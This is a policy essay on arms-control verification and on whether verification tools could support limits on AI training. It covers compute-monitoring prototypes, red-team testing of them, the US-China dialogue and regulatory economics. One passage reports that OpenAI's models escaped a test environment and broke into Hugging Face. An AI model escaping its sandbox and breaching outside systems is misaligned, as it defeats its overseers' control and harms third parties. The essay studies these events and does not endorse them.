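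The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, reported in 2002 that the monitoring system could identify explosions of a tenth of a kiloton in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North America and North Africa. Even a country that muffled its tests could not be confident of hiding one larger than a kiloton or two. In 2006, the half-built network recorded North Korea's first test, which was probably smaller than a kiloton. In 2012, the National Academies reported that detection had improved substantially since 2002. They concluded in both reports that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing them.

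The Senate has not voted on the treaty again. President Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification but did not bring it to a vote, presumably because he expected to lose. The treaty is still not in force thirty years after the United Nations adopted it, because 44 named countries, including the United States and China, must all ratify it first. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position. The evidence may have affected individual senators, but the decision stayed the same even though the two objections of 1999 were technical and the country's leading scientific body largely answered both.

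### Trial inspections for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. In 1993, government experts reviewed 21 possible ways of checking compliance and concluded that some, especially in combination, could be useful. Britain and several other countries then held trial inspections at laboratories, vaccine plants and similar sites to learn whether inspectors could work without exposing trade secrets. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the convention.

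The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a small weapons programme can use the same equipment as a vaccine plant or a brewery. It also argued that inspections would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

The trials partly addressed the worry that inspections would expose secrets, but, like the OpenMined pilot, they did little to address the worry about cheating, because the hosts had no weapons programme to conceal. In September 2001, the New York Times reported that the United States had been running secret biological defence projects, including one that built a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Critics of the American decision could see protecting these projects as the real reason for it, while its defenders could see the projects as proof that the risk from inspections was genuine.

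### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of risk is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon and another wants to prevent it. A deal requires monitoring that is likely enough to detect cheating but does not reveal so much about the monitored state's defences that the other state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

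Suppose that a secret programme costs 4 and has a 20 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth 50 before anyone can respond. The expected gain from trying is 0.2 × 50 − 4, or 6. The state receives a reward worth 10 for keeping the deal. It loses the reward if it succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if it fails and inspectors detect the attempt. If *t* is the chance that they detect a failed attempt, the expected loss is 10(0.2 + 0.8*t*). Ignoring any discount for delay, this exceeds the gain when *t* is above 0.5.

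Now suppose that any inspection thorough enough to raise *t* above 0.4 would also show the other state how to attack successfully. No level of inspection will then work, even though inspectors can check the rule. Equipment that reveals less could raise that limit from 0.4 to 0.6, and any level between 0.5 and 0.6 would then support a deal. Much AI verification equipment is designed for the same purpose. Satellites could also help by raising *t* above 0.5 without inspectors.

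Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that broke the deal would face the same response as it would have without a deal, so neither side would lose by trying one.

They test the argument on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections even though it had ended its weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein feared that inspectors' visits to his palaces and his security service would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had in fact infiltrated inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

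Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. Large warships took years to build and were hard to hide. Britain opposed the inspections that wider limits would have required, partly because inspectors would have seen how small its military stocks had become.

During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could count by satellite. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an exception. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides agreed on narrower inspections, helped by a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The sensor seems to have helped them reach a deal, rather than only removing an excuse for refusing one, because both governments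 wanted a deal and had real secrets to protect.

The theory also fits the early test ban talks, since the Soviet Union repeatedly refused inspections as spying and the only treaty the talks produced, in 1963, needed none. It fits the Senate's 1999 vote less well. In response to those who blame domestic politics, Coe and Vaynman say that hawks oppose arms control because the other side will not accept monitoring strict enough to satisfy them. But by 1999 other governments had accepted far stricter monitoring than the United States had asked for in 1963, and most Republican senators still voted no. One could defend the theory by arguing that ruling out the very smallest tests would have required inspections nobody would accept, but the 2002 and 2012 reports suggest that tests small enough to escape detection would pose little threat to the United States.

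Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible.

### Demanding verification in order to refuse

Governments have also asked for more verification when they did not want an agreement. *The politics of verification*, a study of the talks on the 150-kiloton limit between 1982 and 1990, concludes that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw of seismic methods in general. According to the study, they did this to keep testing weapons.

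A government can gain from such a demand whether or not the other side accepts it. In 1955, Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the superpowers would photograph each other's territory from the air. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the United States would have gained an intelligence windfall if the Soviets had accepted, because they depended on secrecy to hide their weakness, and a propaganda victory if they had refused.

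A military may also resist inspections for reasons other than national security. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders in the 1980s came to believe that their military had resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass the generals but not weaken the country.

A sincere demand for better verification is hard to tell from a pretext until someone meets it. The United States ratified the 150-kiloton limit after it and the Soviet Union agreed on better verification methods, so at least some of the Americans who had raised doubts must have meant them or run out of reasons to refuse. Doubts about a comprehensive ban persisted through every improvement in detection. Many opponents probably held them sincerely, but they also thought the United States might need to test again, so they would have voted against the treaty even if they had trusted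 the seismometers completely.

Some sceptics object to weak enforcement rather than poor detection. In an August paper, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations it knows about, because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Someone who believes this would expect a better seismometer only to help the government detect sooner a violation that it will ignore. Changing that person's mind would take a penalty that the government was clearly willing to impose.

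## Prototypes for verifying limits on AI development, and what has followed from them

A training run leaves few traces outside the building that holds the chips, unlike an underground nuclear test, which sends seismic waves into other countries. Most plans for verifying limits on AI therefore need the monitored country to let in inspectors or their equipment. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must check that the computing work a country declares is what the country says it is, and that the country is not doing other work in secret. Their paper covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months.

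### How inspectors could check a cap

If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs, inspectors would start by finding the chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of hunting for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and a developer can spread one run over many sites. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site, install cameras to check that none leave, and add new chips to the list as factories produce them. They would need access for this, but no new technology. Infrared images can also reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

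To account for the chips' time, the inspectors could then compare each site's register with power-meter readings, which give a separate estimate of how much computing the site has done. Power use alone is a poor guide to the type of work, since a climate simulation can draw as much electricity as a training run. Ansari cites software that combines several measurements and recognises AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the cloud provider cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

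Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical limit that would make the register less important. A site could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry the text that users send to and receive from a finished model, but not the far larger volume of data that chips exchange during a big training run.

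Without such a limit, inspectors need to know what the chips did. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to find out. Network taps record the data entering and leaving the chips, and the site commits to those records so that it cannot change them later. The verifier picks some records at random and has the work behind them repeated on computers with no outside connection, so the site's secrets do not leak. If the results match, the site described that work truthfully. The fast computers that repeat the work do not have to be secure, because small, simple devices compare the results and control what information gets out.

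Random sampling lets a verifier check only a small share of a large site's records. Suppose 5 per cent of the records are false because the site is hiding a forbidden run. A verifier who checks 60 records has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false record (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), whether the site has ten thousand records or ten million. If only 1 per cent are false, the chance falls to 45 per cent, and getting back to 95 per cent would take about 300 checks. Deterrence may require far fewer checks. In the earlier example of two developers who value future cooperation, restraint was the better choice once the chance of detection in each period was above 11 per cent. With 5 per cent of records false, three checks per period would exceed that threshold.

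This arithmetic assumes that repeating the work always exposes a false record and never flags an honest one. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs. If one honest record in a thousand failed the comparison, 60 checks would raise a false alarm in about 6 per cent of periods. Inspectors could accept small differences, but a cheat might then keep a false record within that margin. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run is also an unsolved problem.

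They recommend combining six layers of verification, so that a failure in one need not be fatal.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Logs of the chip's own activity | The chip's supplier may not be trustworthy |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Total computing, compared with declared work | Checking the work probably needs separate, trusted computers |
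| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

If three layers of verification each missed a violation half the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But some failures are related. For example, a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

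### How far the tools have come

Baker and colleagues think that the layers that rely on people could give some assurance after little preparation. They expect states to be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues estimate that rules on data-centre computation would need about five years of effort. Their estimate uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Their scheme needs purpose-built equipment in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust to run the checks.

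Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Governments could already use cloud companies' billing records, for example, but nobody has a working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter inside the chip that counts its calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such a meter, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Space on the chip is not the difficulty, since one design's 10,000 security blocks, each with under 40,000 transistors, would add at most half a per cent to a chip with 80 billion.

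Taps and sensors could be ready sooner because engineers can add them to existing chips, which probably explains the shorter Oxford estimate. Ansari's ratings come from published research, not tests of the equipment, so they are only as accurate as the estimates in that research.

Money should not be a serious obstacle for a government building prototypes. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, a rack of advanced AI hardware for experiments can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. Specialists are harder to find than money. The institute estimates that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and says that most of the promising technologies are not yet working prototypes.

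*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a summer 2026 post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two of the most advanced projects. Amodo is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and building a system to repeat the rack's work. It calls this a pilot, but no outside organisation with secrets to protect appears to be involved, so it is closer to a laboratory prototype. Amodo is also working on ways to prove that a rack's memory is empty, since a site could use leftover memory for hidden work. An early attempt reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

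Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a harder test. It has put monitoring equipment on racks of Nvidia H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded red team is trying to defeat it. The red team decides how to conduct the tests and publishes the results, including failures. If the equipment withstands them, that would be better evidence than a success among willing partners.

Neither company appears to have published results from these tests by mid-November 2026. The design that combines taps with random re-runs is at an even earlier stage. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which presents the same approach, invites critics to look for flaws in the written design before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. A government that asked in late 2026 for proof that it could verify a training cap would therefore have received detailed designs and some unfinished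 experiments. Decision-makers have not yet seen a convincing demonstration, so their inaction so far does not show that one would leave their decisions unchanged.

### Koonin's objections

Some doubt that better equipment would ever be enough to verify limits on AI development. Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, that nuclear inspection works because bombs need large plants and rare materials, whereas AI needs chips that anyone can buy and methods that researchers publish openly. He writes that, from outside, a company training a language model on rented computers looks the same as one forecasting the weather, and that anyone can copy the finished model in seconds.

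That is a strong argument against relying on satellites and spies. Harack and colleagues agree that one country cannot learn much about another's computing without its help. But an inspector who could rerun a sample of the work inside the data centre would soon be able to tell a weather forecast from a language model. Koonin's image of a bedroom laboratory also does not fit the training runs a cap would restrict, which take thousands of chips for months. If better algorithms keep shrinking the run needed for a dangerous model, the image will become more accurate, so a cap may be enforceable only for a time.

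Another common objection is that a powerful state could break into any monitoring device. Ansari answers that the device does not have to withstand the attack if it reliably shows that somebody has tampered with it. International nuclear inspections work on the same principle. Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from diverting uranium, but they can make secret diversion risky. Detection still helps only if it comes in time and the other side acts on it.

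Koonin has two further objections. The first is that countries comply with agreements when doing so requires little sacrifice and break them when it requires a lot, and AI brings both wealth and military power. The second is that AI is already improving medicine, farming and software, so too many people would want any restriction lifted. Verification does not address the second objection, but it partly addresses the first, because Koonin's worry is that democracies would comply openly while authoritarian states would treat the rules as optional.

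Koonin favours narrow agreements on uses such as autonomous weapons and the design of biological weapons, partly because he thinks they would be easier to verify. But Harack and colleagues expect that after five years of work, rules on data-centre computation would be verifiable, while verification of AI-enabled weapons would still be limited because they are mobile and secret. Koonin is right that society would give up less under a ban on such weapons than under a limit on AI development, but inspectors can enter a data centre more easily than they can check the software in every drone.

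### Paying for tools and accepting limits

The clearest call for verification tools is the request to the US government in *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. Eventually, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that society may need the option to buy time.

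The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the ability to slow down later with the backing of a third party, rather than a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Such common knowledge could matter even before any verification equipment exists if developers are in an assurance game, where each would hold back if it expected the others to. But an employee gives up little by signing, and the signature does not bind the employer.

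The Institute for Progress responded within two weeks with 23 recommendations. It proposes a consortium of companies, government and philanthropists, led in part by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing AI models. The consortium would give engineers hardware to experiment on, pay for prizes and coordinate construction of a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. The institute also wants two federal research agencies to fund verification.

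One of its proposals would address the weakness of friendly pilots. Teams would each receive a small cluster of AI chips and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Prizes would go to teams that cheated without being caught and to teams that proved others had cheated.

The institute's staff support this work without being convinced that AI development should slow down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They chose measures they think would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be small. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had signed the July statement, similarly presented the proposals in *Import AI 468* (2026) as a way to give governments more options.

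In the threshold model, somebody can sensibly pay for tools while rejecting the limit those tools would enforce. The government in the earlier example, which faced a cost of 60, adopted the cap after an accident only because it already had a successful prototype. The prototype succeeds in 48 cases out of 100, and a success gains this government about 24 if an accident follows. If the chance of such an accident is one in four, the prototype is worth about 0.25 × 0.48 × 24, or roughly 3, to the government while it still rejects the cap.

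Funding for verification is weak evidence that a government is moving towards a limit. The institute cites Project Vela as a model for AI verification. The US government funded this Cold War research programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests, but continued its own underground tests for decades after the programme began.

So far, governments do not seem to have spent much on AI verification either, and there is little sign of funding on the scale the institute recommends. The clearest example of public funding is the red team at Lucid's test site, which is paid for by a government not named in Amodo's post.

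A lack of tools does not explain why the United States has no limit on domestic AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that the government could make American companies slow down now, with almost no preparation. It could order them to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, and send auditors to check. Later it could let them resume training but require, for example, that 70 per cent of their computing power serve customers and 25 per cent go to safety research that they publish. It could also forbid them to use any model less than nine months old to automate AI research.

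The Institute for Progress, though much less keen on slowing AI development, agrees that the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules without new technology. It objects to such rules because American companies might lose ground to Chinese ones. The lack of tools for verifying limits in China could therefore be holding back a domestic rule. Lifland and colleagues reply that a domestic limit would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and steal some of the methods behind them. A government that accepted this argument would have no technical reason to delay a domestic limit.

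A June 2026 order from the Trump administration set up a voluntary system for companies to share models with federal evaluators and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Koonin writes that the president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. Better monitoring equipment would not have removed that objection.

### The US-China dialogue

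The main international opportunity to discuss verification is the dialogue that the United States and China set up in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Both governments described its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and both promised a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), but neither description mentions verification.

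Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail before the November talks in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said the testing would take place before models are released. Verification is again absent, although officials could be discussing it privately.

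An incident channel can work without verification, because each country chooses what to report, but it may still lead to some of the institutions that verification would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He expected the channel to need technical staff. The Institute for Progress wants the two governments to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, and these staff could begin that work.

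But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He pointed out that China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. A country in that position may want to keep racing.

Chinese officials have also distrusted the motive behind American proposals. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, they dismissed concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser at the time, said that China naturally treats American proposals for limits as a trap. Equipment that reveals little beyond whether a country is complying would ease the fear of spying that Coe and Vaynman stress, but not the suspicion that the limit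 is meant to hold China back.

### Whether alarm created the demand for prototypes

Events in 2026 better fit the view that growing alarm about AI made people want verification than the view that verification research persuaded people to consider limits. The July statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan reports that the breach appears to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the companies. No new prototype prompted the statement, and its signatories complained that the tools did not exist.

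The US-China talks followed a similar course. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest during 2025, even as researchers published detailed verification plans. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the talks resumed in spring 2026 because Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, had alarmed both governments.

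However, the alarm of 2026 cannot have created the whole field. Amodo dates the field's start to a 2020 paper by researchers from companies, universities and think tanks, published a month before the release of GPT-3, an early large language model. Scher and Thiergart's report, the Oxford report, the six-layer plan and Ansari's survey also came before the July breach. Specialists' worry about AI motivated much of this earlier work, years before heads of government shared that worry.

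The earlier research may still have influenced what the alarmed employees asked for. Without it, they might have called for a domestic rule, or for nothing specific, because they would have seen no way to slow down without trusting their rivals. This would fit Kingdon's account of proposals that are ready when a policy window opens. No record of how the signatories settled on their request is available to test this.

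Lucid's experiment could eventually provide a better test. If the red team fails to defeat the equipment, and a government that had called verification impossible then agrees to negotiate a cap without a new scare in between, there will be good reason to think the demonstration changed its position. If that government agrees to negotiate only after the next accident, the equipment may still affect the terms it accepts.

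## Companies that know more than regulators about what is possible

Engineers building verification prototypes want governments to see what their equipment can do, but a company that a rule would bind may prefer to keep quiet about whether the rule is workable. The company often knows more about this than anyone else, because it knows what its engineers have tried and what each method cost, while the regulator may see only the results the company reports. Nvidia has this advantage over Congress in the dispute about locating AI chips, and OpenAI had it when it developed a text watermark and chose not to release it.

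A company that shows it can meet a strict standard cheaply may find that the regulator imposes one. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Carrion Flores (2019) found that environmental innovation, measured by patents, was an important driver of environmental policy in the United States. The evidence is indirect, because the study used emissions to measure how strict policy was, and emissions can fall for other reasons.

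### When a company holds back a solution

*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models what companies do when they expect a regulator to tighten a standard in response to their innovations. The regulator announces a standard, and companies decide how much to spend on developing cheaper ways to meet it. The regulator sees what they have developed and revises the standard, and then the companies compete for customers. The model assumes the regulator can see every technology that exists, so a company can hold back a solution only by not developing it. A company that already had a solution and could hide it would face much the same choice.

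Suppose two companies sell the same product, and its price is $100 minus $1 for every million units they sell in total. Each company chooses how much to produce, given what the other produces. If *c* is a company's cost per unit and *r* is its rival's, the company's profit in millions of dollars is (100 − 2*c* + *r*)²/9. A company therefore loses about twice as much from an increase in its own cost as it gains from an equal increase in its rival's.

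With existing technology, the regulator would settle for a mild standard that costs each company $2 per unit. One company can develop a better technology, but the regulator would then impose a strict standard that costs the innovator $6 per unit. The innovator's profit would depend on whether its rival can copy the technology.

| | Innovator's cost per unit | Rival's cost per unit | Innovator's profit |
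|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology, mild standard | $2 | $2 | $1,067 million |
| Strict standard, rival copies | $6 | $6 | $982 million |
| Strict standard, rival cannot copy | $6 | $20 | $1,296 million |

The company does better by not developing the technology if its rival can copy it. If the rival cannot, the company gains $229 million from the strict standard, minus its research costs. It breaks even, before research costs, when the standard costs the rival $10 per unit. A company with no rivals would never develop the technology, because the strict standard would cut its profit from $2,401 million to $2,209 million.

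Puller's calculations show the same pattern. A monopolist that expects the regulator to revise the standard develops nothing, and the regulator settles for a 77 per cent cut in pollution per unit. If the regulator could commit to a standard in advance, it would require a 90 per cent cut. With two identical companies, commitment makes little difference (the cut is 97 per cent without it and 98 per cent with it), because each company fears that the other will innovate and lead the regulator to adopt a rule that suits only the innovator. But if 80 per cent of any new technology leaks to the rival, neither company innovates.

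These percentages depend on the equations Puller chose, and he does not claim that they apply to other markets. A regulator may also weaken a standard to keep a struggling competitor in business, which leaves the more advanced company with little reason to innovate.

A regulator can choose rules that make disclosure more attractive. *Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries* (Heyes, 1995) showed that an agency can encourage clean technology by waiting before it tightens a standard, presumably because the company has longer to profit from its invention. While better technology can lead a regulator to tighten a standard, it lets the regulator lower a pollution tax. *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Environmental Policy* (Moner-Colonques and Rubio, 2015) found that if each extra unit of pollution does more damage than the last, a monopolist's attempts to influence policy benefit society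 under a tax but not under a standard.

Puller gives several examples of companies that wanted stricter rules. Whirlpool, an appliance maker, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency standards. The oil company Unocal applied for a patent on cleaner petrol in December 1990. The following June, it showed California's air regulator research indicating that refiners could make such petrol fairly cheaply, but it did not mention the patent application. That November, the regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with the application. Unocal announced in January 1995 that it would collect royalties, and courts later allowed it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. The regulator had learned that the standard was feasible, but not what Unocal would charge other refiners to meet it.

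### Exceeding the standard as a signal

A company that wants a stricter rule has to convince a regulator that cannot see its costs. Denicolò (2000), in *A Signalling Model of Environmental Overcompliance*, showed how the company might do so by adopting a clean technology before anyone requires it. In his model, two companies know whether the technology is cheap or expensive, but the government does not. The government wants to require the technology only if it is cheap, and doubts that it is.

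In the same market as before, the old technology has no costs, so each company earns $1,111 million. The clean technology costs company A either $5 or $15 per unit, and in both cases it costs company B $20 per unit more than A. Only A can adopt it early.

If A's cost is $5 and only A adopts the technology, its profit falls by $211 million to $900 million. Once the government requires B to adopt it too, A earns $1,469 million, which is $358 million more than under the old technology, so it recovers its loss within one period of regulation. If A's cost is $15, it would sacrifice $567 million to gain $114 million, so it waits. The government can therefore infer from early adoption that the technology is cheap.

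This inference becomes unreliable if the rule will last much longer than the period in which A complies alone. If the rule lasts five times as long, A gains $570 million in total even with the expensive technology, ignoring any discount for delay. That is slightly more than the sacrifice, so A might bluff. Denicolò finds an equilibrium in which a company with high costs bluffs some of the time, and the government does not always regulate when it sees early adoption. In the published version, *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, he adds that companies may exceed the standard even when a tougher rule would not benefit society.

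*Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* argues that a company with low compliance costs may still choose to do little self-regulation, so that it looks like the rest of its industry and keeps its chance of lenient treatment if regulation comes. Doing more makes regulation less likely, but reveals that the company could afford a strict rule.

If a frontier developer voluntarily adopts an expensive safeguard, regulators have some evidence that this developer can afford it. They do not learn whether smaller developers can afford it, and the frontier developer may be counting on smaller developers being unable to.

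### A clean-air law ahead of the technology

Congress set strict limits on car exhaust in 1970, before any carmaker had shown that it could meet them. In 1967, a cabinet secretary had complained that emission control "tended to meander along" until regulation sped it up. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of control devices.

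The 1970 law required 1975 models to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than 1970 models were allowed to. Manufacturers could ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a one-year suspension. To get it, they had to show that they had made every effort in good faith to meet the limits and that effective technology was not available. Carmakers around the world called the limits unattainable, according to *The CVCC Engine*, a chapter of Honda's company history.

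Volvo, Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester, which made light trucks, applied for the suspension in the spring of 1972. The EPA had data from 500 test vehicles, only one of which had met the limits, and nobody had driven a test car the required 50,000 miles. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, nevertheless refused the applications in May. He predicted that the companies could comply by using catalytic converters, which burn off pollutants in the exhaust.

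Honda, then known mainly for motorcycles, found a way to comply without a converter. In its CVCC engine, a spark lights a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, and the flame spreads into a mixture with much less fuel, which burns more cleanly. A study for the U.S. Department of Transportation found that Honda developed the engine between 1968 and 1972 without help from any government or outside company. In December 1972 the CVCC became the first engine to pass the 1975 standards, according to SlashGear's *What Made Honda's 1972 CVCC Engine Technology So Unique (For The Time)*. Time's *Honda Comes Clean* reported that Honda immediately told the EPA it no longer wanted a postponement.

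Honda's history says that its engineers acted out of social responsibility and not for profit, but Honda stood to gain if larger rivals also had to meet the deadline, as in Puller's model. The enthusiast site Curbside Classic recounts that after the head of General Motors disparaged the engine, Honda bought a Chevrolet Impala, rebuilt its V8 on the same principle and sent it to the EPA for testing. It met the limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The test addressed the obvious objection that an engine for a small car proved little about large American ones.

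### Who had to prove feasibility

The American companies had meanwhile challenged the EPA's refusal in court. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case in February 1973 (*International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*). It agreed that the companies had to produce evidence first, because they held the test data. But they had done so, and their evidence showed that almost no car complied. The EPA had only a prediction to the contrary, so it had to show that its method of prediction was reliable.

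The court found several weaknesses in that method. To predict a car's emissions at 50,000 miles, the EPA multiplied its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars it used 0.80, which meant the cars would get cleaner with age, and it did not explain why. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the technology, used 2.5. For a car emitting 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor gives 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, which is under the 0.41-gram limit, while the academy's gives 0.75 grams, which is over it.

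The D.C. Circuit also compared the harm of wrongly granting a delay with the harm of wrongly refusing one. An unnecessary delay would do little environmental damage, because 1974 models already had to emit 80 per cent less hydrocarbon and 69 per cent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. But refusing a delay that was needed could cause serious economic harm, since about one American job in seven depended on car production.

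How sure a regulator must be that companies can comply before it denies a delay depends on the harm each mistake would cause. Let *D* be the harm from wrongly denying a delay, *G* the harm from wrongly granting one, and *p* the probability that companies can comply. Denying the delay causes less expected harm when (1 − *p*)*D* is less than *pG*, or when *p* is greater than *D*/(*D* + *G*). If a wrong denial is four times as harmful as a wrong grant, the regulator should deny the delay only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that companies can comply. If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. Two regulators with the same evidence can therefore reach opposite decisions if they weigh the harms differently.

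The EPA had assumed that it could correct a mistaken refusal by relaxing the limits later. The court replied that this would hurt whichever company had made the most progress. It thought Ford was ahead of General Motors. If General Motors missed the deadline and the EPA relaxed the limits for everyone, Ford would already have equipped its factories to build cars that cost more and performed worse. A company that expects the regulator to relax the limits when its rivals miss the deadline has less reason to solve the problem early.

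According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the court found that the companies had shown the technology was not available and that the EPA had failed to offset their evidence. The court sent the case back for further proceedings but did not order a suspension.

### The delay that followed

Ruckelshaus held new hearings and granted the one-year delay in April 1973, with temporary limits in place of the original ones. His decision appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), which gives these limits in grams per mile:

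| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limits, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original limits, 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Temporary national limits, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Temporary California limits, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

He accepted that engines like Honda's could meet the original limits, despite earlier claims that no engine could. But Americans would buy at least ten million cars that year, and manufacturers could not switch to such engines in time to supply more than a fraction of them.

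Most cars would therefore need catalytic converters, which the industry had never made on that scale. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted the carmakers' warnings about production, since they had an obvious interest in a delay. But he gave weight to similar warnings from two companies that made converters or parts for them, because a delay would cost those companies sales. As a compromise, he set limits that would force manufacturers to fit converters first in California, which bought about a tenth of new cars.

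He also estimated, using cautious assumptions, the share of each company's sales that could meet the original limits: at least 93 per cent for General Motors, 55 per cent for Ford, 26 per cent for American Motors and International Harvester, and none for Chrysler. If General Motors could comply with almost all its cars, Chrysler's failure was not good evidence that the limits were impossible. Chrysler had also reported that up to 40 per cent of its converters failed. The Senate Committee on Public Works volume records the EPA's view that Chrysler's tests put unusual strain on the engine, and that components had failed about ten times as often in such tests as on the road.

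Negative results from a company that wants a delay are weak evidence unless somebody can check how hard the company tried. The law's good-faith requirement was meant to deal with this, but Ruckelshaus did not rule on whether companies had met it in 1972, and the court decided the case without relying on it.

Honda's engine does not seem to have changed the main decision. Congress had adopted the limits two years before the engine met them, and the EPA granted the delay a few months after it did. Congress and the EPA then postponed the original limits several more times. The hydrocarbon limit did not apply nationwide until the 1980 model year, and the carbon monoxide limit did not until 1981.

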